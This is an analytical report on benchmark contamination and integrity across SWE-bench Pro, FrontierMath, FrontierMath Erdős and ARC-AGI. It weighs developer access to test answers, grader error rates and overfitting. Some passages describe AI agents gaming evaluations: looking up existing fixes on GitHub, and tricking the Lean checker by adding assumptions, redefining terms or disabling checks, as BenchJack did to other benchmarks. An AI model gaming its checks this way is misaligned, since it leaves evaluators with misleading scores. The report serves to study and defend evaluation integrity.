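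Under equal limits, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 8.5 points lower on the commercial problems than on the public ones. Some published comparisons show a much larger drop. Morph compares a public score of 42.7% with a commercial score of 9.1%, a drop of almost 34 points, but the public score comes from newer runs that had no cost limit and up to 250 turns, according to Scale AI's *SWE-bench_Pro-os* page.

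Scale's margins of error are also probably too narrow. They are about the size you would get by treating every problem as independent, but problems from the same project tend to be similar in difficulty. Deng and colleagues found some public projects where every model scored below 10% and others where some models scored above 50%. The commercial set includes only 18 startups, so replacing a few of them could change the scores noticeably.

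### Rival explanations

The two sets differ in several ways besides whether models could have seen the code. The drop therefore doesn't by itself support Scale Labs' conclusion that private code gives a more realistic measure of how well models generalise.

The benchmark's design suggests contamination as the explanation for the gap between public and private scores, but publishing the problems doesn't seem to have widened that gap much. Scale ran the 2025 tests at about the time it published the problems, so those models can't have trained on the published set, yet GPT-5 already lost 10 points. In 2026 the best models lost about as many points, but the drop was smaller relative to their public scores, at 9% to 27%, compared with 39% for GPT-5 on its high setting. Contamination could still explain part of the original gap, because the open-source projects and their fixes were online long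 before Scale turned them into a benchmark.

The startups' code may be harder to work on. Popular open-source projects often have good documentation because strangers need it to find their way around, while a startup's programmers can ask a colleague. The mix of programming languages could also matter. On the public set, models generally do better on Python and Go than on JavaScript and TypeScript, so a commercial set with more TypeScript would produce lower scores even if no model had memorised anything.

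Changing the harness can shift a score by as much as the gap. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* scores GPT-5.4 at 50.5% on the public problems with a plain command-line harness and 54.7% with OpenAI's own coding tool. Scale reports 59.1%. A smaller version, GPT-5.4 nano, rose from 37.4% to 52.1% when CAIS switched to OpenAI's tool.

The harness can even change which model scores higher. GPT-5.4 beats Claude Opus 4.6 by 7 points on Scale's public leaderboard but loses by 6 on the public problems in CAIS's command-line harness. Its 4-point loss on Scale's commercial leaderboard therefore may not mean that it had memorised public answers. CAIS also found that agents in such harnesses could look up existing fixes in a project's history or on GitHub unless someone blocked them. Searching GitHub helps only with public code, so it would widen the gap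 between public and commercial scores.

### Comparisons that would separate them

The held-out set would be a limited check because its problems also come from public projects, so a model may have seen the fixes. A higher score on the public problems than on the held-out ones would suggest training on the published benchmark. But if the two scores matched, developers could still have trained the model on both sets of projects.

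A better experiment would have engineers write new problems for both the public projects and the startups' code, matched for language and size. Models would then attempt them in the same harness, without internet access. Suppose a model scores 60% on the old public problems and 50% on the old private ones, then 52% and 50% on the new ones. The code is the same in both rounds, so about 8 of the original 10 points probably came from having seen the old fixes, and the other 2 from differences in the code or the model's familiarity with it. Human engineers could attempt a sample of old and new problems to check that the new ones aren't harder.

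Datacurve's benchmark DeepSWE already provides a version of the public half of this experiment. It has 113 new problems on 91 open-source projects, and Epoch AI notes that the solutions were never added to those projects. Nobody seems to have published a matching set of problems for the same startups' code.

### Errors in SWE-bench Pro's graders

Keeping code private also doesn't fix bad tests. Scale had tried to prevent the problems found in SWE-bench Verified by adding a list of requirements to each description, along with any function names the tests used. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%.

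OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of all 731 public problems, still found many of them broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 for closer review. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while engineers, five to a problem, counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the set was broken and retracted its recommendation. Many of the tests were again too strict or checked for things that the description left out, while others were too lax and passed incomplete fixes. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a study of AI-written tests, kept 461 of the same 731 problems after its own quality check.

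Datacurve measured how often the graders make mistakes. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 problems at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had an AI judge decide whether each fix really worked. SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of the correct fixes and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. Datacurve was promoting DeepSWE as a rival benchmark and relied on an AI judge, so its numbers deserve some caution, but they are broadly consistent with OpenAI's audit.

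If those error rates held for the whole public set, a model that fixed every bug correctly would score about 76%. Morph lists a score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic, the model's developer, obtained with its own harness. Either the graders are more accurate than Datacurve's sample suggests, or the model has become very good at producing what the tests expect. That skill could come from memory, from practice on similar problems, or from an understanding of how a project's programmers tend to write code.

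Scale released a revised public set of 642 problems in September 2026 and reports that the original fix for each problem passes its tests. This confirms that each problem has a solution, but the original fix would also pass a test that requires a function name missing from the problem description.

These audits looked at public problems. Scale built the commercial problems in much the same way, so they probably have similar faults, and a difference in how often those faults occur is another possible cause of the gap. If a model correctly fixes 60% of the bugs in both sets, but the tests reject 24% of correct fixes in the public set and 34% in the commercial set, its score will be 6 points lower on the commercial set with no difference in ability.

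### Is private code more representative?

The commercial set is probably the better guide for a company that wants a model to work on its private software. The model has to learn an unfamiliar codebase with its own conventions, as it would on the job. But 18 early-stage startups that were willing to share their code with Scale are a narrow sample, and their software may have little in common with a bank's 30-year-old payment system. The problems are also tidier than real work, because they come with written requirements and automatic tests.

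Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes another benchmark on private code, with problems such as correcting billing, calculating taxes and moving customers between systems. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%. The problems look closer to ordinary business programming, but there are only ten, so they can't represent much of it.

When the code is hidden, outsiders can't look for faults the way they did in both public versions. They can't find a test that demands a function name the problem doesn't mention, check the mix of languages, or rerun a model to see whether a surprising score holds up. They also have to trust the organisation that runs the test. Meta, whose Muse Spark 1.1 leads both of Scale's leaderboards, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. Outsiders can't check the commercial set for favouritism, though the stake isn't evidence of it.

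In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail that includes audit results, leakage checks, the hidden requirements that tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset. Scale could do much of this for the commercial set without releasing the code. It could publish scores by language and by project, and let outside engineers review a sample of the problems under a confidentiality agreement. A company choosing a model for its own programmers could also build a small test from bugs it has already fixed, which would let it inspect every problem and try the model on its own code.

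## FrontierMath: a private test whose funder holds most of the answers

Meta owns almost half of the company that runs SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI has even closer ties to FrontierMath, a private benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for the problems, owns them and can read most of the solutions.

The research organisation Epoch AI built FrontierMath with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. Tiers 1–3 originally had 300 problems, ranging from undergraduate level to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 added 50 at research level. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, a model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. A script checks only the answer against the key, not the reasoning. The key is therefore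 unusually useful for cheating, because a model may only have to remember one number per problem, compared with about 100 lines of code for a typical fix on SWE-bench Pro.

### What OpenAI bought

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. To prevent leaks, it had contributors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email about the problems or use online editors. Many contributors didn't know that OpenAI was paying for the work. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and got it only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented o3 and reported a FrontierMath score of about 25%. Epoch then thanked OpenAI in a new version of its paper, but didn't mention that OpenAI could see the problems.

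After critics raised the matter online the following month, Epoch set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It had every problem and solution, except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also acknowledged that its contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

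Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, as of 2026, OpenAI had all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems, with solutions. Epoch held out the other 20 completely.

Epoch said in January 2025 that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally. Some critics told Epoch to get the promise in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help much, since outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept the promise and developers don't always notice what they are training on. A written promise would at least have raised the penalty if a whistleblower exposed a breach, though it wouldn't have made getting caught more likely.

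OpenAI could also benefit from the problems without training on them. It had already used them to test o3 in-house. A laboratory that has the questions and answers can score every experimental model and keep whatever changes help, while its rivals get a score only when Epoch tests one of their models. It can also see what kinds of problems to commission for training. Epoch's job advertisements offered mathematicians $300 to $1,000 per problem, so a thousand similar ones would probably cost $1 million or less, plus overheads. A leading laboratory could easily afford that, and training on the new problems would also teach a model a good deal of mathematics.

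During the dispute, Epoch's lead mathematician personally believed that OpenAI's o3 score was legitimate, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until the held-out set was ready. Epoch's own results for OpenAI's models later differed from the company's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page lists some innocent explanations, such as a more powerful harness, more computing time, or OpenAI's use of an earlier set of 180 problems.

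### Scores on the held-out problems

The split creates a natural experiment. If access helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on equally hard problems whose solutions Epoch withheld. The table gives results for three models. The GPT-5 Pro figures, from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* comparison of October 2025, combine two runs. The counts for Tiers 1–3 are approximate because Epoch published only percentages.

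| Model | Tier | Solved, OpenAI has the solution | Solved, held out | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | about 123 of 237 (52%) | about 22 of 53 (42%) | about 0.2 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as unlikely as the real one. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 Tier 4 problems. If those 15 were a random draw from the 48, the chance that exactly 5 would be among OpenAI's 28 is

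C(28,5) × C(20,10) / C(48,15) = 1.7%,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding all the other splits that are no more likely than this one gives 2.7%.

GPT-5.2 Pro did much better on the problems that OpenAI didn't have. The difference is statistically significant, but cheating would be expected to produce the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* correctly concludes that there is "no evidence of over-fitting". However, the result suggests that the held-out problems are easier, which makes the experiment less useful. An advantage from access could go unnoticed if it only partly offset the extra difficulty of the 28 problems OpenAI had. The Tier 4 rows also don't count as three separate confirmations, because all three models attempted the same 48 problems.

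OpenAI's access to problems can explain only part of the Tier 4 scores. GPT-5.2 Pro solved only five of the 28 problems that OpenAI had. Even if it solved all five because of that access, its score without them would be 21% instead of 31%. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the score would be 23% instead of 38%. A model that had memorised the answer key would have solved nearly all 28, so neither model had memorised it.

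A comparison with 20 held-out problems can detect only a very large advantage. If a model solves 5 of the 20, it has to solve at least 16 of the other 28 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. If it solves 10 of the 20, it needs 23 of the 28, which is also a gap of 32 percentage points. Because luck can shrink the observed gap, the true advantage has to be about 40 points for the comparison to detect it four times in five. Even if the two sets were equally hard, the comparison would miss a 20-point advantage about three times in four.

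On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the others, but that could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 4-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage, so they neither show that access helped nor rule out a moderate effect. If access explained the entire gap, the model's overall score without it would be about 42% instead of 50%. Epoch would need almost 400 problems in each group to detect a 10-point advantage reliably, more than the whole benchmark contains.

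The comparison also can't detect anything that raises both scores equally. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has the held-out questions and lacks only their answers, so it could study the questions or pay mathematicians to solve them. In Tier 4, the held-out questions pass through OpenAI's servers whenever Epoch tests an OpenAI model, as when it ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website. There is no sign that OpenAI collected the questions this way. If OpenAI used its own 28 problems to decide what kind of mathematics to train on, its models would probably also improve on the 20 held-out ones, and some of that improvement would be honest.

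Epoch could learn more by comparing developers. If Anthropic's models, which never had access, also scored 30 points higher on the held-out Tier 4 problems, that would mean the held-out problems are easier. If they did equally well on both groups, the gap in OpenAI's scores would be harder to explain.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

Errors in the answer key can also distort these comparisons. Epoch AI originally had mathematicians review a random sample of FrontierMath problems a second time, and they found errors in about 1 in 20. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported uncorrected errors in 2% of problems but used 10% as a conservative estimate of the true rate.

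Epoch then used AI to help check the problems. By May 2026 this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, and Epoch believed that most of the flags were right. Human reviewers went through the problems before Epoch released a second version on 12 June, which corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Scores rose across the board, but the ranking of the models stayed similar.

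Epoch's corrections in January 2026 show how strong models can expose errors. The grader for one Tier 4 problem had rejected correct answers from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. One of the public sample problems contained a mistake, and several models had correctly answered the question as printed. When several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, a mathematician knows which problem to check. Older models failed most of the problems, so their wrong answers revealed little about the key.

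Secrecy probably helped the errors survive, since few people could look for them. Epoch had published only 12 of the 350 problems. A developer has good reason to report an error that denies its model credit for a correct answer, but OpenAI was the only developer that could compare its models' answers with the key, which it had for 265 problems.

However, publishing the problems might not have been enough to get their errors corrected. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that the first public sample problem contained a nonsensical formula, which the problem's author confirmed, and that apparently nobody had told Epoch. Errors in public benchmarks also go uncorrected for a long time. A clean-up of a public collection of about 4,400 competition problems edited 14.6% of them, and SWE-bench Pro's public problems had many faults too. Difficulty may have mattered more than secrecy,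 because checking a research-level problem can take an expert almost as long as solving it. If the problems had been public, other developers could have started using their models to find mistakes as soon as the models were good enough, which might have saved some months.

The errors in the old answer key could still help show whether OpenAI's models memorised the answers. A model that works out a problem is unlikely to give the key's wrong answer unless it makes the same mistake as the problem's author. If OpenAI's models gave these wrong answers more often than other developers' models did, memorisation would be the most likely explanation. Epoch could check this in its records of past tests, at least for problems where the correction changed only the answer.

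Epoch has since started to check other people's tests as well. In October 2026 it launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as an initiative for auditing AI benchmarks.

### Saturation by a developer without access

Epoch's scores from June 2026 put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first on the corrected benchmark, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a Tier 4 score of 97.6% for that model, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The corrected Tier 4 has 41 unpublished problems, so GPT-6 Astra missed one and Fable 5.1 missed five. Later that month, GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026).

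FrontierMath is now saturated, and Anthropic's results are good evidence that a model can score this high without gaming the test. Anthropic had no access to OpenAI's solutions, and its model led the table in June. OpenAI's lead of four problems in September could be due to luck, greater ability or some lasting benefit from access. The held-out set is now little help in telling these explanations apart, because a model that solves nearly every problem can't do much better on the ones its developer has seen.

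### FrontierMath Erdős

On 1 September 2026 Epoch released a benchmark that has no answer key. It consists of 68 conjectures, a few of which are parts of the same problem, taken from a website where Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Of the 1,217 problems there, 652 were unsolved in August 2026. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom chose the most interesting and difficult ones, requiring that a human solution would be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

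Each conjecture is a statement in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A model must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean, and a computer checks every step. The model works on its own for up to 72 hours and can spend up to $300 on computing. It has no internet access, but it can use mathematical software and search a library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

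Epoch gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. It disproved problem 74, on colouring infinite graphs, for $218 and proved problem 126, on the prime factors of sums, for $247. Two older OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none.

OpenAI hadn't published prices for GPT-6 Astra when Adamczewski and Bloom ran the test, so they used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. They later recalculated every cost and found that failed attempts had cost up to $572. They left out a third solution, a disproof of problem 1, because its cost of $405 was over the budget.

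Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 at the age of 18, was probably the oldest open problem on the list. The task is to find how small the largest of n different positive whole numbers can be if no two groups of them have the same sum. Powers of two meet this condition. With 1, 2, 4 and 8, for example, every group has a different sum, and the largest number is half of 2⁴. Mathematicians had found ways to get the largest number down to about 22% of 2ⁿ, and Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that it can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as you like if n is large enough.

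In further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, but two other problems in only one attempt out of three. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The difference between the official scores, two out of 68 against none, could be chance. The repeated successes show that GPT-6 Astra can reliably solve at least two of the problems, although the other models didn't get the same extra attempts.

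### Cheating without an answer key

In August 2026, nobody had a solution to any of these 68 conjectures, so no solution could leak. Even if OpenAI had owned all of them, it would have had no answers to memorise. Epoch can therefore publish everything, including the Lean statements and the testing software, and let outsiders look for mistakes. Fewer people could look for errors in FrontierMath because its answers had to stay secret.

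Publishing the statements matters because a mistake in one is probably the easiest way to get undeserved credit. Lean checks whether a proof matches the formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement matches what Erdős meant. If the original problem concerned positive whole numbers and the Lean version accidentally included zero, a model might disprove it with a trivial example. Google DeepMind's library of formal conjectures supplied 50 of the 68 statements. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one, but Epoch was still looking for more expert reviewers when it announced the benchmark.

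Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI system resolved nine formal statements of Erdős problems. The statements covered seven problems, but the system unambiguously resolved only four of them. For one of the others, the result depended on which meaning of "density" the reader chose.

A forgotten publication could also contain a solution. When GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem that no earlier model had solved, it appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Finding an old proof of an Erdős conjecture would be useful to mathematicians, but it would show skill at searching the literature. Bloom reduced this risk by choosing mostly problems that many people have worked on. Several earlier AI successes were on obscure Erdős problems that needed only small changes to known methods.

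Attacks on the checking software look harder. A model might try to trick Lean, much as BenchJack tricked other benchmarks' software, by adding the conjecture as an assumption, redefining a term or switching off part of the checking. Epoch uses a program called Comparator to prevent this. It takes only the text of the proof from the model's computer, compares the statement and its definitions with trusted copies, rejects extra assumptions and rechecks the whole proof. Epoch concedes that Lean surely has bugs, but expects false proofs to be very rare and fairly easy to recognise.

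Ordinary contamination will return as mathematicians and AI systems publish solutions. Epoch can then leave out any problem that someone solved before a model's training data ended, and compare all models on the rest. This won't exclude problems whose solutions a developer keeps secret. A company could spend millions of dollars on the 68 conjectures, then train its next model on the unpublished proofs so that it can reproduce them within the $300 limit. The score would exaggerate what the model can do for $300. But the company would first have to solve the problems, so gaming the test this way costs at least as much as solving them honestly.

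### Why few abilities suit this kind of test

An unsolved problem makes a good test item only if someone can easily and reliably recognise a correct solution. Epoch's related benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, mostly avoids formal proofs by using problems whose solution is a concrete object, such as a graph or an algorithm, that a program can check. By the end of July 2026 it had 50 problems, and AI had solved three, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for that month. But most open questions in mathematics call for a general proof. Some of the checking programs were also unreliable, which led Epoch to remove two problems in July. It estimates that 10–40% of the problems may have no solution in the required form.

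Lean covers much more of mathematics and lets a model get credit for disproving a conjecture. However, a model may find a correct argument and run out of money before writing it in Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, on how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean. FrontierMath Erdős may therefore underestimate how good models are at mathematics.

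Most other abilities lack such a check. A programmer can sometimes write a formal specification and prove that the code meets it, but bug reports rarely include a specification, and SWE-bench Pro shows how often ordinary tests give wrong results. No program can prove that medical advice is sound or that an essay is worth reading. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even their mathematics benchmark measures how well a model solves problems, not how well it finds good ones.

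Open problems are also useful only for testing the strongest models. Four of the five models in Epoch's test scored zero, so a school choosing a mathematics tutor would learn nothing from their scores. Epoch AI's *AI in math* page summarises an argument by Epoch's Greg Burnham that new reasoning benchmarks have to give up at least one of four things: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading and tasks at which human experts still beat AI. FrontierMath Erdős keeps easy grading but gives up short tasks, and no human expert had solved its problems.

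First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems whose answers are harder to grade. The problems come from the contributors' own research, and the contributors have solved them but haven't published the solutions. For the third round, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) tested five AI systems on ten such problems over four days, and thirty experts then met for two days to grade the anonymised answers. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36 in total, and a more elaborate system built on it solved nine for $1,888. The experts also judged qualities that Lean can't check, and found that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately.

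The organisers published the problems, solutions and reports on 14 October, nine days after testing ended. Publishing this quickly greatly shortens the time the material must stay secret and lets outsiders look for mistakes sooner. But every round needs new problems from mathematicians who have just solved something suitable, and enough experts to read the answers.

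## ARC-AGI: hidden puzzles and yearly replacement

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are easier to renew than First Proof because ordinary people can solve the puzzles and a program can grade them. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs the series, keeps many of the puzzles hidden, and aims to release a new version about once a year.

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. One rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. The puzzles require no factual knowledge, and each has a different rule. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that the benchmark's defining feature is that nobody should be able to prepare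 for any puzzle in advance.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but a puzzle takes people about 300 seconds instead of 30. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by pressing keys and clicking on cells.

ARC Prize publishes some puzzles and splits the rest into two hidden sets. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set, which means sending the puzzles to outside servers. It keeps the fully private set for an annual contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, where entries run without internet access. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 puzzles in each hidden set. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private.

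### ARC Prize's rules

When ARC Prize introduced verified scores in November 2025, it said organisations were using ARC-AGI results to promote new models and raise money. It also announced donations from five AI laboratories, though it gives sponsors no special access to the hidden puzzles.

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires every provider to agree not to keep the puzzles it receives. ARC Prize concedes that some could still leak over time. It can't easily check what happens on a developer's servers, and it sends the puzzles there often. Its results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cover six reasoning levels in two harnesses, so that one model ran through the semi-private games at least twelve times.

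ARC Prize also tells developers not to use its tests for repeated rounds of testing and feedback during development. This should limit adaptive overfitting, but the policy sets no maximum number of tests. It does cap the cost of a run on the semi-private set at $10,000. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all twelve runs cost more than $17,000. Overspending doesn't make the test less secure, but it suggests that ARC Prize doesn't always follow its written rules.

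Independent researchers face a stricter check than large companies. They have to publish their code, and ARC Prize reads it to make sure it doesn't record sensitive information or contact unknown services. For closed commercial models, ARC Prize has to rely on contracts and trust.

If someone breaks the rules, ARC Prize can remove their results, announce the removal and ban them permanently. That would embarrass a company that had built a product launch around its score, but if a company secretly kept the puzzles, outsiders would find little evidence of it.

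### How closely two scores must agree

Before ARC Prize accepts an independent submission, it compares the system's public and semi-private scores. The two scores may differ by up to 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. A system that had memorised the public puzzles would do much better on those, so the comparison could expose it. Like the comparison on FrontierMath, it would not detect training that raises both scores.

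The 3-point limit is very tight for a set of 120 puzzles. A system that can solve half of all such puzzles will score more than 3 points above or below 50% about half the time, if its successes are independent. ARC Prize would therefore reject many honest systems if it applied the limit mechanically.

The 15-point limit has the opposite problem. Until September 2026, the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was below 8%. A system could have scored 14% on the public games from memory and zero on the hidden ones, and still have stayed within the limit.

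ARC Prize has also given conflicting accounts of which games are harder. Its testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, but its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes them as easier. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private games. These scores fit the technical report better. The conflict matters because a public score 10 points above the hidden one would be suspicious if the public games were harder but unremarkable if they were easier.

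### What a narrowing gap means

ARC Prize also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time. Anyone can train on the public puzzles, so models are more likely to have overfitted to them. ARC Prize argues that a narrowing gap can be a sign that the semi-private puzzles are leaking or that models have overfitted to them too.

But the gap can also narrow because models have improved. Suppose a model can really solve a share a of the puzzles in either set. Among those it can't solve, it has memorised the answers to a share p of the public puzzles and a share s of the semi-private ones. Its public score is a + p(1 − a), its semi-private score is a + s(1 − a), and the gap is

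(p − s)(1 − a).

A leak raises s and narrows the gap. Real progress also narrows it by raising a, because a better model can solve many puzzles that an older one could only answer from memory.

Say a is 40%, p is 50% and s is zero, so the model scores 70% on the public puzzles and 40% on the hidden ones. If some hidden puzzles leak and s rises to 30%, the hidden score rises to 58% and the gap falls from 30 points to 12. The gap also falls to 12 points if nothing leaks but a rises to 76%, because the scores become 88% and 76%. You can distinguish these two cases by the public score, which stays at 70% after the leak. But if a new model is more capable and has also seen leaked puzzles, you can't tell from the two scores how much capability and the leak each contributed.

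As with SWE-bench Pro, a more direct check would compare each model's scores on the old semi-private puzzles with its scores on new ones of the same difficulty.

### Revenue as a safeguard

ARC Prize tests a commercial service only if the service earns more than $10 million a month. The rule is meant to ensure "sufficient commercial generalization pressure against benchmark overfitting", presumably because a company with many paying customers needs a model that is good at more than tests.

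This reasoning has some merit. A start-up trying to impress investors may have few customers who would notice if its model was weak, and the rule keeps such companies away from the semi-private set. A large company also has more to lose from a public ban.

However, customers don't pay for help with coloured grids. If a company trains a good coding model on a million look-alike puzzles, the model will probably still write good code, so customers have no reason to leave and may never find out that the puzzle score was misleading. A high score is also worth more to a company with more revenue. For a company that earns $10 million a month, a headline result that increased sales by 1% for a year would be worth $1.2 million. OpenAI put its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the opening paragraph of its GPT-6 Astra announcement.

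ARC Prize's analysis also casts doubt on the argument. Chollet and colleagues believe that leading models have overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and they cite as evidence a model from Google, which has many customers.

### Learning the format without seeing the hidden puzzles

The evidence comes from ARC Prize's test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive each grid as rows of numbers, which ARC-AGI's software displays to people as colours. ARC Prize's prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or the colours, but the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta.

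The model's training data almost certainly included ARC-AGI material, which is unsurprising because the public puzzles have been on GitHub since 2019 and many researchers have written about them. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the overfitting was accidental or intentional, or how much it raised scores.

A developer could automate this preparation. ARC Prize describes a loop in which a model writes new puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and then trains on its own reasoning. Millions of these puzzles could cover most of the kinds of rule in the hidden set. Keeping the hidden puzzles secret does little to prevent this if they resemble the public ones. In the earlier arithmetic, g is so high that giving hidden items more weight no longer helps.

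NVARC, a team from Nvidia, won the 2025 competition partly by training a small model on large numbers of synthetic puzzles, which the rules allowed. The model scored 24% on the fully private set, and NVARC published its method.

Such training is arguably gaming because Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. A model that has practised on a million similar puzzles has much less to learn from the next one, so its score rises even if it is no better at learning. Some progress is also possible without such preparation. CompressARC, a tiny system that trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve, gets about 20% on ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles.

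Still, a model that solves a hidden puzzle has done more than recall an answer, because it has to find a rule that it hasn't seen in quite that form. ARC Prize itself publishes training puzzles so that systems can learn basic concepts such as objects and simple geometry, and Chollet and colleagues accept that reasoning models have shown some real ability to adapt.

Scores on the next version are a rough test of whether the skill carries over. According to ARC Prize (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 led the commercial models on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025 with 37.6%. Three months later its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. If work on grid puzzles had made models much better at learning unfamiliar rules, Opus 4.6 would probably have scored higher. But ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploration and a long memory, so the low score could have other causes.

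Heavy training on look-alike puzzles probably counts as gaming when a developer presents the score as evidence of general intelligence. If the developer claims only that its model is good at grid puzzles, the improvement is real. A developer could provide better evidence by training two versions of a model, one with the look-alikes and one without, and comparing them on unrelated reasoning tests.

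### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to make this kind of preparation harder. The hidden games share few mechanics with the public ones. The designers also checked the games against each other, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. The official leaderboard leaves out scores on the public games. To show why, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human players' moves.

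The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. A model that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, so a model that completes only the first of five levels, as efficiently as a person, gets 6.7% for the game. A model that did this in about four of the 55 semi-private games and completed no levels in the rest would score 0.5% overall.

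The best models started at roughly that level. In May, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-6 Astra's results followed on 3 September. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that OpenAI's next model was the first to reach 100%. The last three rows of the table come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which covers the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December.

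| Model | Score published, 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
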